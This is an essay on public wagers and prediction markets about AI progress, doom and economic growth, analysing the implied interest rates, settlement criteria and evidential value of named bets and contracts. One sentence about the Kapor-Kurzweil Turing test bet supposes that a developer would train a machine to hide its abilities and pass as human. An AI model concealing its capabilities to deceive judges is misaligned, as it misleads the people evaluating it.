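The sceptic in a prepaid bet is lending money to someone who doesn't expect to need savings. The more sincerely the pessimist believes the forecast, the less likely they are to have the money when it is due. According to the Econlib post, the pessimist might offer $2 in 12 years for each dollar received today if they can provide collateral, and perhaps $4 if they can't, which are annual interest rates of about 5.9% and 12.2%. A lender would charge the higher rate if it expected half of the borrowers without collateral to default.

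Collateral protects the lender, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet. A pessimist who has to lock up $20,000 until 2030 to receive $10,000 today has less to spend than before. A house is better collateral because the owner can keep living in it, but a homeowner can usually get a mortgage and so has less need of the bet.

None of this matters much when the stakes are small. Yudkowsky can spend the $100 now and earn $200 in 2030 if he has to pay it. A bet large enough to be a serious test of belief needs collateral, a very trustworthy pessimist, or a sceptic who can afford to lose the money.

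### Bets with Greg Colbourn and Daniel Kokotajlo

Vasco Grilo made a much larger prepaid bet in 2024 with Greg Colbourn, an investor who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will owe €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo plans to give the money to an animal welfare charity.

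Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, calculated that the bet would beat investing in shares if he could expect to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn would owe him. He expected to receive 90%, mainly because he trusted Colbourn.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter, objected that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000 four years later. The bet's terms, doubling the money in three years and eight months, amount to a real interest rate of about 21% a year. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him, whatever his assets, because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, half the rate of the bet, but the loan's rate might rise.

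Colbourn gave other reasons for accepting. He wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said, and would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger altogether. He also thought money would do more than twice as much good at PauseAI in 2024 as in 2028, and that his investments would more than double if the world survived. Either belief would make the bet attractive even if he thought extinction very unlikely. His acceptance is therefore poor evidence that he believed in the 50% probability the odds seem to imply, though it shows he was willing to risk a substantial sum on a public commitment.

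Another commenter thought such bets set a bad example, because observers learn less from anyone's bets if people accept poor odds to publicise a cause. Colbourn denied that the odds were poor, since he saw about a 50% chance of never having to repay.

Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and to sell a rental house if he lost, but couldn't find a good way to guarantee payment. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract secured against the house would probably be unenforceable. An escrow agent or an automated cryptocurrency contract would have tied up the funds. One commenter suggested that a pessimist who expected to die should spend everything on preventing the catastrophe and default on the bet if it didn't come. Colbourn rejected this, saying that sacrificing the common good for short-term gain had created the danger.

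In 2026 Colbourn accepted $250 from Caplan and promised to repay $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan (2026) noted in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that this would double his money in less than four years, whereas the bet with Yudkowsky would take far longer. The implied interest rate is more than three times as high, although the odds look identical.

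Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster known for short timelines, made a deal that costs the recipient of the money far less. He took $1,000 and will repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. Ramana Kumar, the agreed arbiter, will make the final judgement in the middle of that year on whether there is convincing evidence of AGI. The guidelines require a system that can, at least in theory, match or beat any human in virtually every relevant domain. It should also be able to solve difficult mathematical problems unlike any in its training data.

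The table compares the four bets, assuming that Kokotajlo's runs for seven years:

| Bet | Paid in advance | To repay, before inflation | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | at least 19% |
| Kokotajlo's deal | $1,000 | $1,100 | 1.4% |

Kokotajlo would have been sensible to accept even if he had expected AGI in 2100, because few banks would lend to him so cheaply. His opponent may have given up more by making the deal. If they could have earned a real return of 2% elsewhere, $1,000 would have grown to about $1,149 in seven years, which is more than they can win.

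None of the four bets had reached its deadline by December 2026.

Some people with short timelines don't particularly want money now either. One forecaster proposed exchanging work instead. Colleagues who expected AGI later would act for five years as if his timelines were right, so he would get their help while it could still make a difference. Afterwards, he would act as if their timelines were right. But it would be hard to check whether anyone kept their promise.

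### Spending, saving and careers

Caplan has never met a pessimist who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. Others ask whether pessimists still save for retirement. How much their behaviour ought to change depends on how likely they think catastrophe is.

Consider someone who divides their savings between the years before and after 2030, and would normally spend half in each. Suppose that the savings earn no interest and the benefit of spending follows a logarithm (*θ* = 1). With a chance *p* of dying in 2030, they should choose early spending *a* and later spending *b* to maximise

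ln(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(*b*)

The best choice is to spend a share of 1/(2 − *p*) before 2030:

| Chance of doom in 2030 | Share of savings to spend before then |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

Someone who put the chance that AI ends the world at 20% would change their behavior so little that friends would hardly notice. They should still have a pension. So should someone during the Cold War who saw a 2% yearly risk of nuclear war, since that implied a 55% chance of getting through the next 30 years. Caplan's complaint is much stronger against people who say 90%. Some of them reply that savings matter only if they survive, so they should plan for survival. That justifies keeping some savings, but not continuing to save as before.

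Even a convinced pessimist might not spend more on themselves. They might give the money to a campaign, as Colbourn did with Grilo's €10,000, or avoid odd financial behaviour because they want politicians to take them seriously. Lenders also limit how much anyone can borrow, and a person who borrows heavily because they expect to die in 2030 may lose their house if they are wrong.

Under the right conditions, private choices can reveal a lot about what people believe. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster, predicted that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. In a field experiment in the weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012, *The Economics of Faith*) offered followers of his Family Radio network $5 at once or a larger amount, up to $500, four weeks later. Nearly all preferred the $5 to any later amount. Seventh-day Adventists, who also believe that Christ will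 return soon but didn't accept the date, showed ordinary levels of impatience.

Someone who prefers $5 now to $500 later behaves as if the chance of being able to use the later money is below 1%. The choices were private, so the followers weren't trying to impress each other, and they never had to repay anything. They also had less to gain from the $5 than it seems, because a follower who already had $5 to spare could have spent that before 21 May and chosen the $500 in case Camping was wrong.

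The same method would reveal much less about most people who fear AI, because they don't name a date. Someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe spread over ten years should expect only a 0.17% chance in any four weeks, so the experimenters would have to distinguish people who wanted $5.00 from those who wanted $5.01. They could offer a choice over several years instead, but the answers would depend mostly on interest rates.

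Taking a pay cut to work on AI safety is better evidence that someone takes the risk seriously than of how likely they think it is. A programmer who leaves a $200,000 job to earn $100,000 in AI safety gives up $100,000 a year, ten times the sum initially involved in Grilo and Colbourn's bet if a euro is worth about a dollar. The programmer very likely thinks the danger is real, but may also like the work or the colleagues. An altruist who put the chance of extinction at 5% could make the same move as one who put it at 90%.

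## What public wagers about AI have settled

Two people who have agreed on odds and a payment date still have to choose an event that will settle their disagreement. They usually have to pick something easy to measure in place of a broader claim, and the result may not show who was right about that claim.

### Five metals and one decade

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether a growing population would run short of raw materials. Ehrlich expected materials to become scarcer and more expensive. Simon thought people would respond to high prices by using less, finding new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling, so that prices would end up lower than before. He let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period, and Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, over ten years. If the basket's price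 rose over that period after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would.

In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. *Luck or Insight?*, a later analysis of the bet, reports a 36% fall in the metals' real price. The two figures are consistent if the men settled in 1990 dollars. The metals would have cost about $1,600 by then if their price had kept up with inflation, and $576 is 36% of that.

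Ehrlich would have won the same bet from most other starting years, although many writers have treated the result as proof that resources aren't running out. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) calculated the outcome of the ten-year bet for every starting year from 1900, using inflation-adjusted prices. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5%, and 59% of bets lasting 25 years. The decade from 1980 was among the 15 worst for him.

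This is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it looks, because the periods overlap. A bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. An earlier study, which Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won five of those.

The answer also depends on how the price is measured. *Luck or Insight?* divides the price of the metals by blue-collar hourly pay, so a metal becomes cheaper if its price rises more slowly than wages. By this measure, Simon wins 54% of the ten-year bets up to 2019. The original contract was void if the United States was at war on the settlement date, and leaving out the war years raises his share to 70%. But the men had agreed to adjust for inflation, not wages, and someone who thinks metals are becoming scarcer could accept that wages have risen even faster than metal prices.

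Lawn (2010) argues in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices couldn't settle a dispute about absolute scarcity, because they reflect how scarce one resource is compared with others. Ehrlich and Simon themselves later disagreed about what to measure at least as much as about what would happen. Ehrlich's side proposed a new bet that 15 trends would worsen between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide, temperature, air pollution in Asia and the number of species. Simon refused because he considered the trends too disconnected from human welfare, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026).

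Simon's win should not have changed most people's minds much. Recessions and wars also move metal prices, so he might win, say, 65% of such bets if his theory were right and 45% if it were wrong. On those figures, someone who had been undecided should have become about 59% sure that he was right (0.65 / (0.65 + 0.45)).

### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong claimed at least a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven milestones and offered an even-odds bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by the start of 2026. They also offered the same bet with a deadline of 2030, but required opponents to stake $3 for every $1 they staked themselves.

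Two people accepted. One risked $500 to win $500 on the 2026 deadline. The other, Nathan Helm-Burger, risked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 deadline, which made sense only if he thought there was at least a 75% chance that two or more milestones would be met by then.

Barnett soon regretted the list. The table gives his later view of each milestone:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
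| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on $1 billion of hardware | The computing power used in training was doubling every six months, fast enough to get there |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
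| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that reliably washes and stacks dishes at about human speed | Probably still a good bet against |
| Tesla cars that make less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | A low bar, since most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

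Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December, though both could have waited. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% on each subject, and Barnett doubted that it had met this condition. He conceded anyway because he expected to lose and thought that a win would probably rest on a technicality.

Some of what the bettors learned was only about the tests. When they made their offer, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%, which made the 90% milestone look remote. But that score came from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and nobody had tried training a larger one for the task. After a better model scored far higher a few months later, Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were simple exercises. He decided that MATH had been easy all along, and moved his median forecast for AGI forward by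 only a few years. A reader replied that this was still news about AI, because it meant existing models could already do more than anyone had realised. Both points are reasonable, since the low score had made the test look harder and the models look weaker than they were.

For at least two of the milestones, extending the existing trend would have predicted that Barnett and Besiroglu would lose, and Barnett later admitted that he hadn't checked the trends. About three years after the offer, AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones but not those for a dishwashing robot and a nearly faultless self-driving car. Progress on written problems therefore hadn't slowed down, and the list was a decent test of whether it would.

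The bet was a poor test of the claim that had provoked it. Several readers pointed out that someone who saw a 30% chance of dangerous AI by 2029 had no obvious reason to bet at even odds on anything. Barnett answered that the milestones were far easier than AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should think AI would very probably reach them. This is a fair argument that if AI had reached none of the milestones by 2026, AGI by 2029 would have looked very unlikely. But AI could reach all of them with AGI still decades away, so losing the bet didn't oblige Barnett to accept the original claim.

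His own two forecasts moved by very different amounts. Over about two years, he said, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams went from roughly 2030 to 2025, while his median date for AI that radically transforms human life went from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected regulation, wars and other setbacks to delay the transformation until long after the software was impressive.

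### An economics exam

In his other early wager, Barnett bet on fast progress. In January 2023 Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on his midterm exam in labour economics. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and expected the same of AI. Caplan's *AI Bet!* gives the terms. By 30 January 2029 he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may try each exam once. If it gets an A on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500; otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500.

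Caplan marks the exams himself, so the terms allow an appeal. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking was unfair, the economist Alex Tabarrok can replace the exam with an older one. The bet is cancelled if this happens more than four times.

Three months later a reader gave GPT-4 the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B within three years and perhaps an A by 2029. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* he wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me", but he didn't concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. If exam results are independent, an AI with about a 90% chance of an A on each exam would get fewer than five As in six exams about 11% of the time. So Caplan could refuse to concede and still think that AI had already become an A student.

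Caplan first suspected that the model had seen his published answers during training. To test this, he gave it an exam from another course, which he described in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). That grade makes memorised answers a poor explanation for the earlier result. The bet formally runs until 2029, but there is little doubt about the outcome. In early 2025, the prediction site Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning.

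The jump from a D to an A within months was good evidence of rapid progress, and it surprised a sceptic who had written down what he expected. The A itself means less than it may seem to, partly because Caplan gives an A for 60 marks out of 100. GPT-4 got 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing car mechanics because, he said, it failed to apply basic supply and demand. It did best when asked to report what an economist on the reading list had argued. One commenter on the original bet doubted that exam results would be a good guide to AI's performance at work, and another pointed out that passing exams has little economic value. An employer would have learned more from a bet on whether AI could do a junior economist's job for a month.

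### Wagers still open

Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, bet on a broader set of tasks at the end of 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten, some that ordinary people can do and others that only exceptional people can, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

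At these odds, Brundage needs at least a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Marcus and Brundage explained that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence. In January 2025, the median forecaster on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance, implying an expected loss of about $16,000. That forecast shows how generous his offer looked at the time, but it predates most of the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so it is a poor guide to his chances now.

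The required number of tasks matters as much as their content. If AI has a 90% chance of managing each task independently, it has a 93% chance of managing at least eight of the ten. If its chance on each task is 80%, that falls to 68%. In practice the tasks aren't independent, and the hardest few could decide the result. Brundage loses if the judges reject three pieces of work as not brilliant enough, even if AI does the other seven tasks perfectly.

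Neither man had won by late 2026. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He was still confident in September 2026. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) returned to the list and argued that machines still struggle with many things that smart people can usually do, such as not making things up. But he is one of the bettors, and the panel decides who wins.

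In February 2026, the essayist Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that AI would have no dramatic effects on the economy over the next three years. One condition was that no occupational category in the US government's employment statistics would lose half its jobs. Kling pointed out in *AI and the Economy* that deBoer wins only if every condition holds, so he could lose because one tiny category fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Suppose there are 800 categories, each with an independent 0.1% chance of halving for some ordinary reason. The chance that at least one halves is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55%. DeBoer could avoid this problem by counting only large occupations or by betting on total employment. Kling still gave him about a 60% chance of winning.

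Vasco Grilo, who described his prepaid bet in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, did bet on a broad measure. In September 2025 he made a $2,000 bet with the forecaster David Manheim that US unemployment in 2027 will be lower than 8%. The bet is undecided because 2027 hasn't started. Official figures will settle it easily, but we may not learn much about AI from them. US unemployment went above 8% after the 2008 financial crisis and again in 2020, so an ordinary recession could win the bet for Manheim. AI could also push people out of work without raising the rate, because someone who loses a clerical job to AI and retires early isn't looking for a job and so isn't counted as unemployed.

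The oldest open wager is from 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In a Turing test, judges chat by text with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. Under the rules of this bet, each of three judges talks to every candidate for two hours, and the machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The long interviews rule out a machine that can manage only a few minutes of small talk. But judges would also recognize a machine that answered every question instantly and correctly, so a developer who wanted to win would have to train it to hide its abilities. Forecasters on Manifold gave a machine a 63% chance of passing in time, according to an early 2025 copy of *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

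### The growth wager of August 2026

William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet on US output per head, a measure that no developer can train a model to pass. They bet Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that it will grow explosively by the end of 2033. The $60,000 and $240,000 in the first section are the totals of three bets. MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. If MacAskill wins, the money goes to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks.

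The bettors agreed on the terms over two days on the social network X, and most of the clauses deal with a particular way in which the result could be wrong. Moll suggested measuring growth from the previous peak. In the table, output per head stood at 100 before any slump:

| What happens | Growth over the last year | Amount above the previous peak | Does fast growth win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output falls to 85, then returns to 100 in a year | 18% | 0% | No |
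| Output falls to 85, then reaches 110 in a year | 29% | 10% | Not yet |
| Output goes from 100 to 115 in a year | 15% | 15% | Yes |

Without the rule, the fast-growth side would win in the first case, although people would be no richer than before the slump. The drawback is that a real boom that starts in a deep recession has to last longer before it counts. The peak must also be at least a year old. If the bettors included the latest quarters, a steadily growing economy would keep setting new peaks, and even output growing 30% a year would never be 15% above the previous peak.

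MacAskill proposed counting only human beings in the population, because if official statistics included a billion AI systems, output per head could collapse during a boom. But the bettors still use official output figures, which leave out most things that people get for free. If an AI gave everyone excellent free medical advice, spending on doctors might fall and the official figures could miss much of the benefit.

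Holden Karnofsky and Caplan dealt with this problem differently. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, which would take average growth of about 7% a year. Caplan is to judge what output really was, including production that the official figures leave out. This protects Karnofsky from bad statistics but requires him to trust his opponent, and Caplan acknowledged this and said he would try to deserve the trust. Barnett wins another bet, with a sceptic, if either world output or world energy use rises 30% above its previous peak in a single year, according to Bet On It. Energy use is a useful second measure because factories run by AI would need power even if nobody recorded their output.

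Karnofsky also wins if world output falls to half its 2024 level, since he expects AI to have extreme effects but isn't sure they will be good. The August wager has no such clause. If AI caused a disaster that halved US output, Moll and Ho would win, although the fast-growth side might feel it had been right about AI's power. Despite the document's title, the terms also don't require AI to cause the growth, so the fast-growth side could win because of a major war or a large enough accounting shift. US output per head grew by more than 15% in 1942, as the country mobilised for war, and Ireland's official output rose by about 25% in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved assets there.

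Data revisions are another source of error, because a settled bet stays settled even if statisticians later lower their growth estimate. The bettors' rule for close calls reduces this risk, but it covers estimates only up to 15.5%, so a first estimate of 15.6% would settle the bet at once in favour of fast growth, even if the next estimate were 14%. The rule slightly favours the side betting on fast growth, since an upward revision to an old quarter can still win the bet at any time before early 2034, while a downward revision can't undo a win.

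The bettors adjust the payments for consumer prices. Otherwise, each year of inflation would reduce the real value of what the losers owe. At 3% inflation, the $40,000 that Moll might owe would grow to about $49,000 in seven years. The adjustment doesn't solve the problem, discussed in the previous section, that money may matter less to people who have become much richer.

The bettors have put no money in escrow and call their agreement an honour commitment backed by their reputations. This means Ho doesn't have to lock up $200,000 until 2034, but the winners will depend on the losers being able and willing to pay. The terms I have described also don't cover a bettor's death. Under Karnofsky and Caplan's terms, a death cancels the payment, but a substitute judge still declares a winner.

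A neutral third party is supposed to settle the bet if the government stops publishing the figures or the result is ambiguous, but the bettors will choose that person later, when each side may know which candidates would favour it. Agreeing on someone would have been easier in August 2026, when neither side knew what the dispute would be about.

A win for MacAskill would be strong evidence for his view if no war or accounting shift explained it, because US output per head hasn't grown this fast since the Second World War. A loss would be weaker evidence against it, because someone who expects explosive growth in the 2040s might give it only a 10% chance of arriving by 2033, and would have little reason to change their mind if it didn't.

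### A crash measured by revenue

By May 2025, two members of the Effective Altruism Forum had bet on whether the "AI market" would crash, and they defined a crash by the revenue of AI companies. In autumn 2026, Nvidia lost almost half its market value in a sell-off that most investors would call a crash in AI shares. But the companies' revenues stayed far above the thresholds in the bet, with Nvidia taking in more than $115 billion a quarter, so correctly predicting the sell-off would not have won the bet.

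Revenue shows whether customers are paying for AI, whereas a share price can fall because interest rates rise or a chief executive resigns. It would have been a good criterion if the bettors had disagreed about whether businesses would keep buying AI. But it fits badly with the word "market", since people who warn of an AI bubble usually mean that investors are paying too much. Revenue can keep growing long after investors have lost most of their money. It can also look healthier than it is if chipmakers finance their own customers, which is one of Michael Burry's complaints.

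People betting on whether share prices will fall would have to agree on an index, how far it must fall from its peak, and whether a single day at that level is enough. Nvidia rose 31.5% on the Monday after its worst Friday, so a rule based on one day's closing price could produce a different winner from one based on a monthly average.

Caplan nearly lost a bet because of a similar mismatch. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, against someone who thought the union was about to fall apart. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left on 31 January 2020, a month too late for Caplan to lose. He would have lost if Britain had left on the original date in March 2019, even though the rest of the union was still intact.

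Before agreeing to a criterion, each bettor could describe a future in which they would be right about the dispute and still lose the bet. If such a future is easy to imagine, the bettors need a different criterion. The market bet fails this test because share prices could fall by two-thirds while sales keep rising.

### Compared with a position in shares

*Better lucky than good* treats the metals bet as a short sale, with Simon shorting Ehrlich's basket. An investor who shorted the five metals in 1980 might have earned about the same, but few people would remember the trade. It would have had no named opponent and no stated claim about population, and the investor could have closed it in 1983 without telling anyone.

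Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no reply. A signed bet would have forced Musk to define "smarter" and to pay if his prediction failed. Karnofsky and Caplan's bet also requires the loser to concede publicly within three months.

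Barnett's concession was more informative than most investors' accounts of their losses. He went through the milestones one by one and explained where his reasoning had gone wrong, including errors that a reader wouldn't have spotted from the result. In his letters after July 2026, Aschenbrenner blamed the construction of his fund and left his forecast as it was. But losing a public wager doesn't always change the loser's mind either. The climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from Hugh Ellsaesser after temperatures in 1990 set records on all three measures they were using. According to Donella Meadows, Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion hadn't changed.

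The stakes are usually too small to make bettors do much research. Barnett and Besiroglu put up $500 for each of their bets, and Barnett didn't look closely at the MATH problems until months later. A fund manager with $500 million at stake would have paid someone to read the problems first. Ho's $200,000 is an exception among the AI wagers, though far less than the $46 billion of Nvidia shares on loan to short sellers in November 2026.

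The people who take these bets are also unrepresentative. Barnett was surprised that so few wanted his, and one reader wondered whether people with short timelines believed what they said. The low return may also have put people off. Helm-Burger stood to gain 33% over nearly eight years, or about 3.8% a year, which is less than shares have usually returned. Another possible reason is that most readers, like Barnett himself, hadn't noticed how weak the benchmarks were. A wager between two people shows only that they disagreed enough to make it, whereas a share price combines the views of everyone who trades.

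It would take a long series of wagers to identify the better forecaster. Someone who wins 60% of bets at even odds in the long run would win at least six out of ten 63% of the time, but a person tossing a coin would do so 38% of the time. The AI wagers decided so far provide fewer than ten separate tests. The milestone bets and the exam bet both depended on the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Barnett lost on the milestones, where he had bet against fast progress, and all but won on the exam, where he had bet on it.

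## What prediction markets on AI measure

A private wager needs two people who disagree and trust each other to pay. On a prediction market, anyone can take either side of a published contract because the exchange holds the money until the contract settles. News sites report the price as the probability of an event, such as OpenAI announcing AGI. For contracts on AI, this interpretation can be badly wrong, often because the rule that settles the contract covers something much narrower than the headline.

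### How a contract trades

The two biggest exchanges are Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi's customers trade in dollars, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises the exchange. Polymarket opened in 2020 and runs on cryptocurrency. It could not operate in the United States from 2022 to 2025, and sports account for 63% of its trades, according to an encyclopedia entry reprinted in Omni's *Kristersson har gått om Andersson hos Polymarket*.

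On both exchanges, a "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. If one trader offers 60 cents for "yes" and another offers 40 cents for "no", the exchange takes their combined dollar and gives each the share they bid for. Since a "yes" and a "no" together always pay $1, selling "no" at 37.3 cents amounts to buying "yes" at 62.7 cents.

In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* let traders bet on the company's value when it first sold shares to the public. For the bracket from $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion, a "yes" share cost 68.3 cents and a "no" share 37.3 cents, so the pair cost $1.056 and would pay $1. The site displayed a probability of 65.5%, halfway between the 68.3% implied by the "yes" price and the 62.7% implied by the "no" price. A trader who put the chance at 65% would have expected to lose money on either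 share.

Manifold users trade with play money on questions they write themselves. A formula sets a price at all times, so they can trade without waiting for a partner. One market from 2025, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, stood at 9%. The question included a definition of AGI, but it would resolve only on whether OpenAI claimed to have reached it. With play money, traders don't have to tie up savings for years, but they also have less reason to research whether a price is wrong.

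### What the AI contracts pay for

Polymarket lists monthly contracts on which company will have the "best AI model". It has settled them by the rankings of Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) notes that these scores reflect users' preferences and do not test ability. In mid-October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,507. On a chess-style rating scale, an 18-point lead corresponds to users preferring Gemini's answer to Claude's about 53% of the time.

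*AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chance of winning the October contract was below 1%. OpenAI had no model in the top ten of Arena's overall ranking, but its GPT-6 Astra was second in Arena's separate ranking for building web pages. The price therefore didn't show whether OpenAI had fallen behind as a developer.

A Kalshi market on programming pays on whichever company's model leads the "Coding Average" on the website of LiveBench, a test of AI models, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Later corrections to the table don't count. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) explains that if a company without a contract comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing. In August Anthropic led OpenAI by 85.99 points to 83.94. Traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while an eight-member panel's median estimate of its chance of winning was 35%. The panel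 gave OpenAI 36.7% and unlisted companies 9.5%. Seven of the eight thought the most likely upset was a new OpenAI model specialised in programming.

Contracts on model releases attract far more money. According to The Information, bets on a single OpenAI release reached nearly $10 million in one week around the end of 2025. These contracts must define "release", because a company may give a new model to a few hundred business customers weeks before everyone else.

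The AGI contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi pay if OpenAI announces AGI by a deadline. Polymarket's contract for 2025 required OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" to announce that it had created AGI, with OpenAI as the main source, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. About 1,000 traders exchanged $358,000 on it, and the last "yes" shares sold for a tenth of a cent. Kalshi's contract requires the announcement to be "verified from OpenAI", as quoted on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*.

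These contracts test a company's words. Suppose a trader sees a 5% chance that OpenAI builds AGI this year and a 60% chance that it would then say so. The trader also sees a 10% chance that OpenAI makes the claim without having built it. The chance of an announcement is

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 12.5%

which is close to the actual price in June 2026, although this trader thinks AGI is very unlikely. If the announcement came, the trader would put the chance that it was true at only 0.03 / 0.125, or 24%. Statements by anybody else don't settle the contract. In September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, according to the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026), and holders of "yes" shares gained nothing from that directly.

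The last main contract is on whether the "AI bubble" bursts by the end of 2026. To win, "yes" needs three events from a list, with a 90-day limit. The list includes:

- Nvidia's shares closing 50% below their record high;
- a fund of chipmakers' shares closing 40% below its high;
- another big supplier, such as TSMC or Broadcom, closing 50% below its high;
- bankruptcy at OpenAI or Anthropic, or a takeover of OpenAI;
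- the rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, staying at $1 an hour or less for five days.

Polymarket showed a 24% chance of this in May 2026. By 10 October it had dropped to 6%, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) described as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December". The Nasdaq had peaked four days earlier. On 20 November Nvidia closed 47% below its high, Broadcom 37% and TSMC 35%, according to Richter's *Fear Erupts, AI Stocks Tank, but so Do Gold, Silver, Cryptos* (2026). Nvidia needed to fall about another 6% to meet its condition. By 1 December the main index of chip shares was down 45%, so the fund on the list had probably met a condition too. A trader who bought "yes" in October expecting AI shares to crash was right about the shares, but the bet still needed two more events to pay out.

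*Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) reports a study in which researchers at Cambridge and the London Business School estimated a probability of up to 97% that US shares were in a bubble at the end of September. This estimate is consistent with the price of 6 cents, because a bubble may not burst by New Year's Eve, or may burst without bankrupting anyone.

The table gives the latest prices found for each kind of contract.

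| Contract | Price of "yes" | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google has the best model at the end of October 2026 | 70¢ | 13 October 2026 | 吳 |
| Anthropic leads LiveBench coding on 31 December 2026 | almost 60¢ | 27 August 2026 | 商傳媒 |
| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 (Kalshi) | 15¢ | April 2026 | Solflare |
| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2027 (Kalshi) | 26¢ | April 2026 | Solflare |
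| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2029 (Kalshi) | 44¢ | April 2026 | Solflare |
| The AI bubble bursts by the end of 2026 | 6¢ | 10 October 2026 | 24/7 Wall St. |

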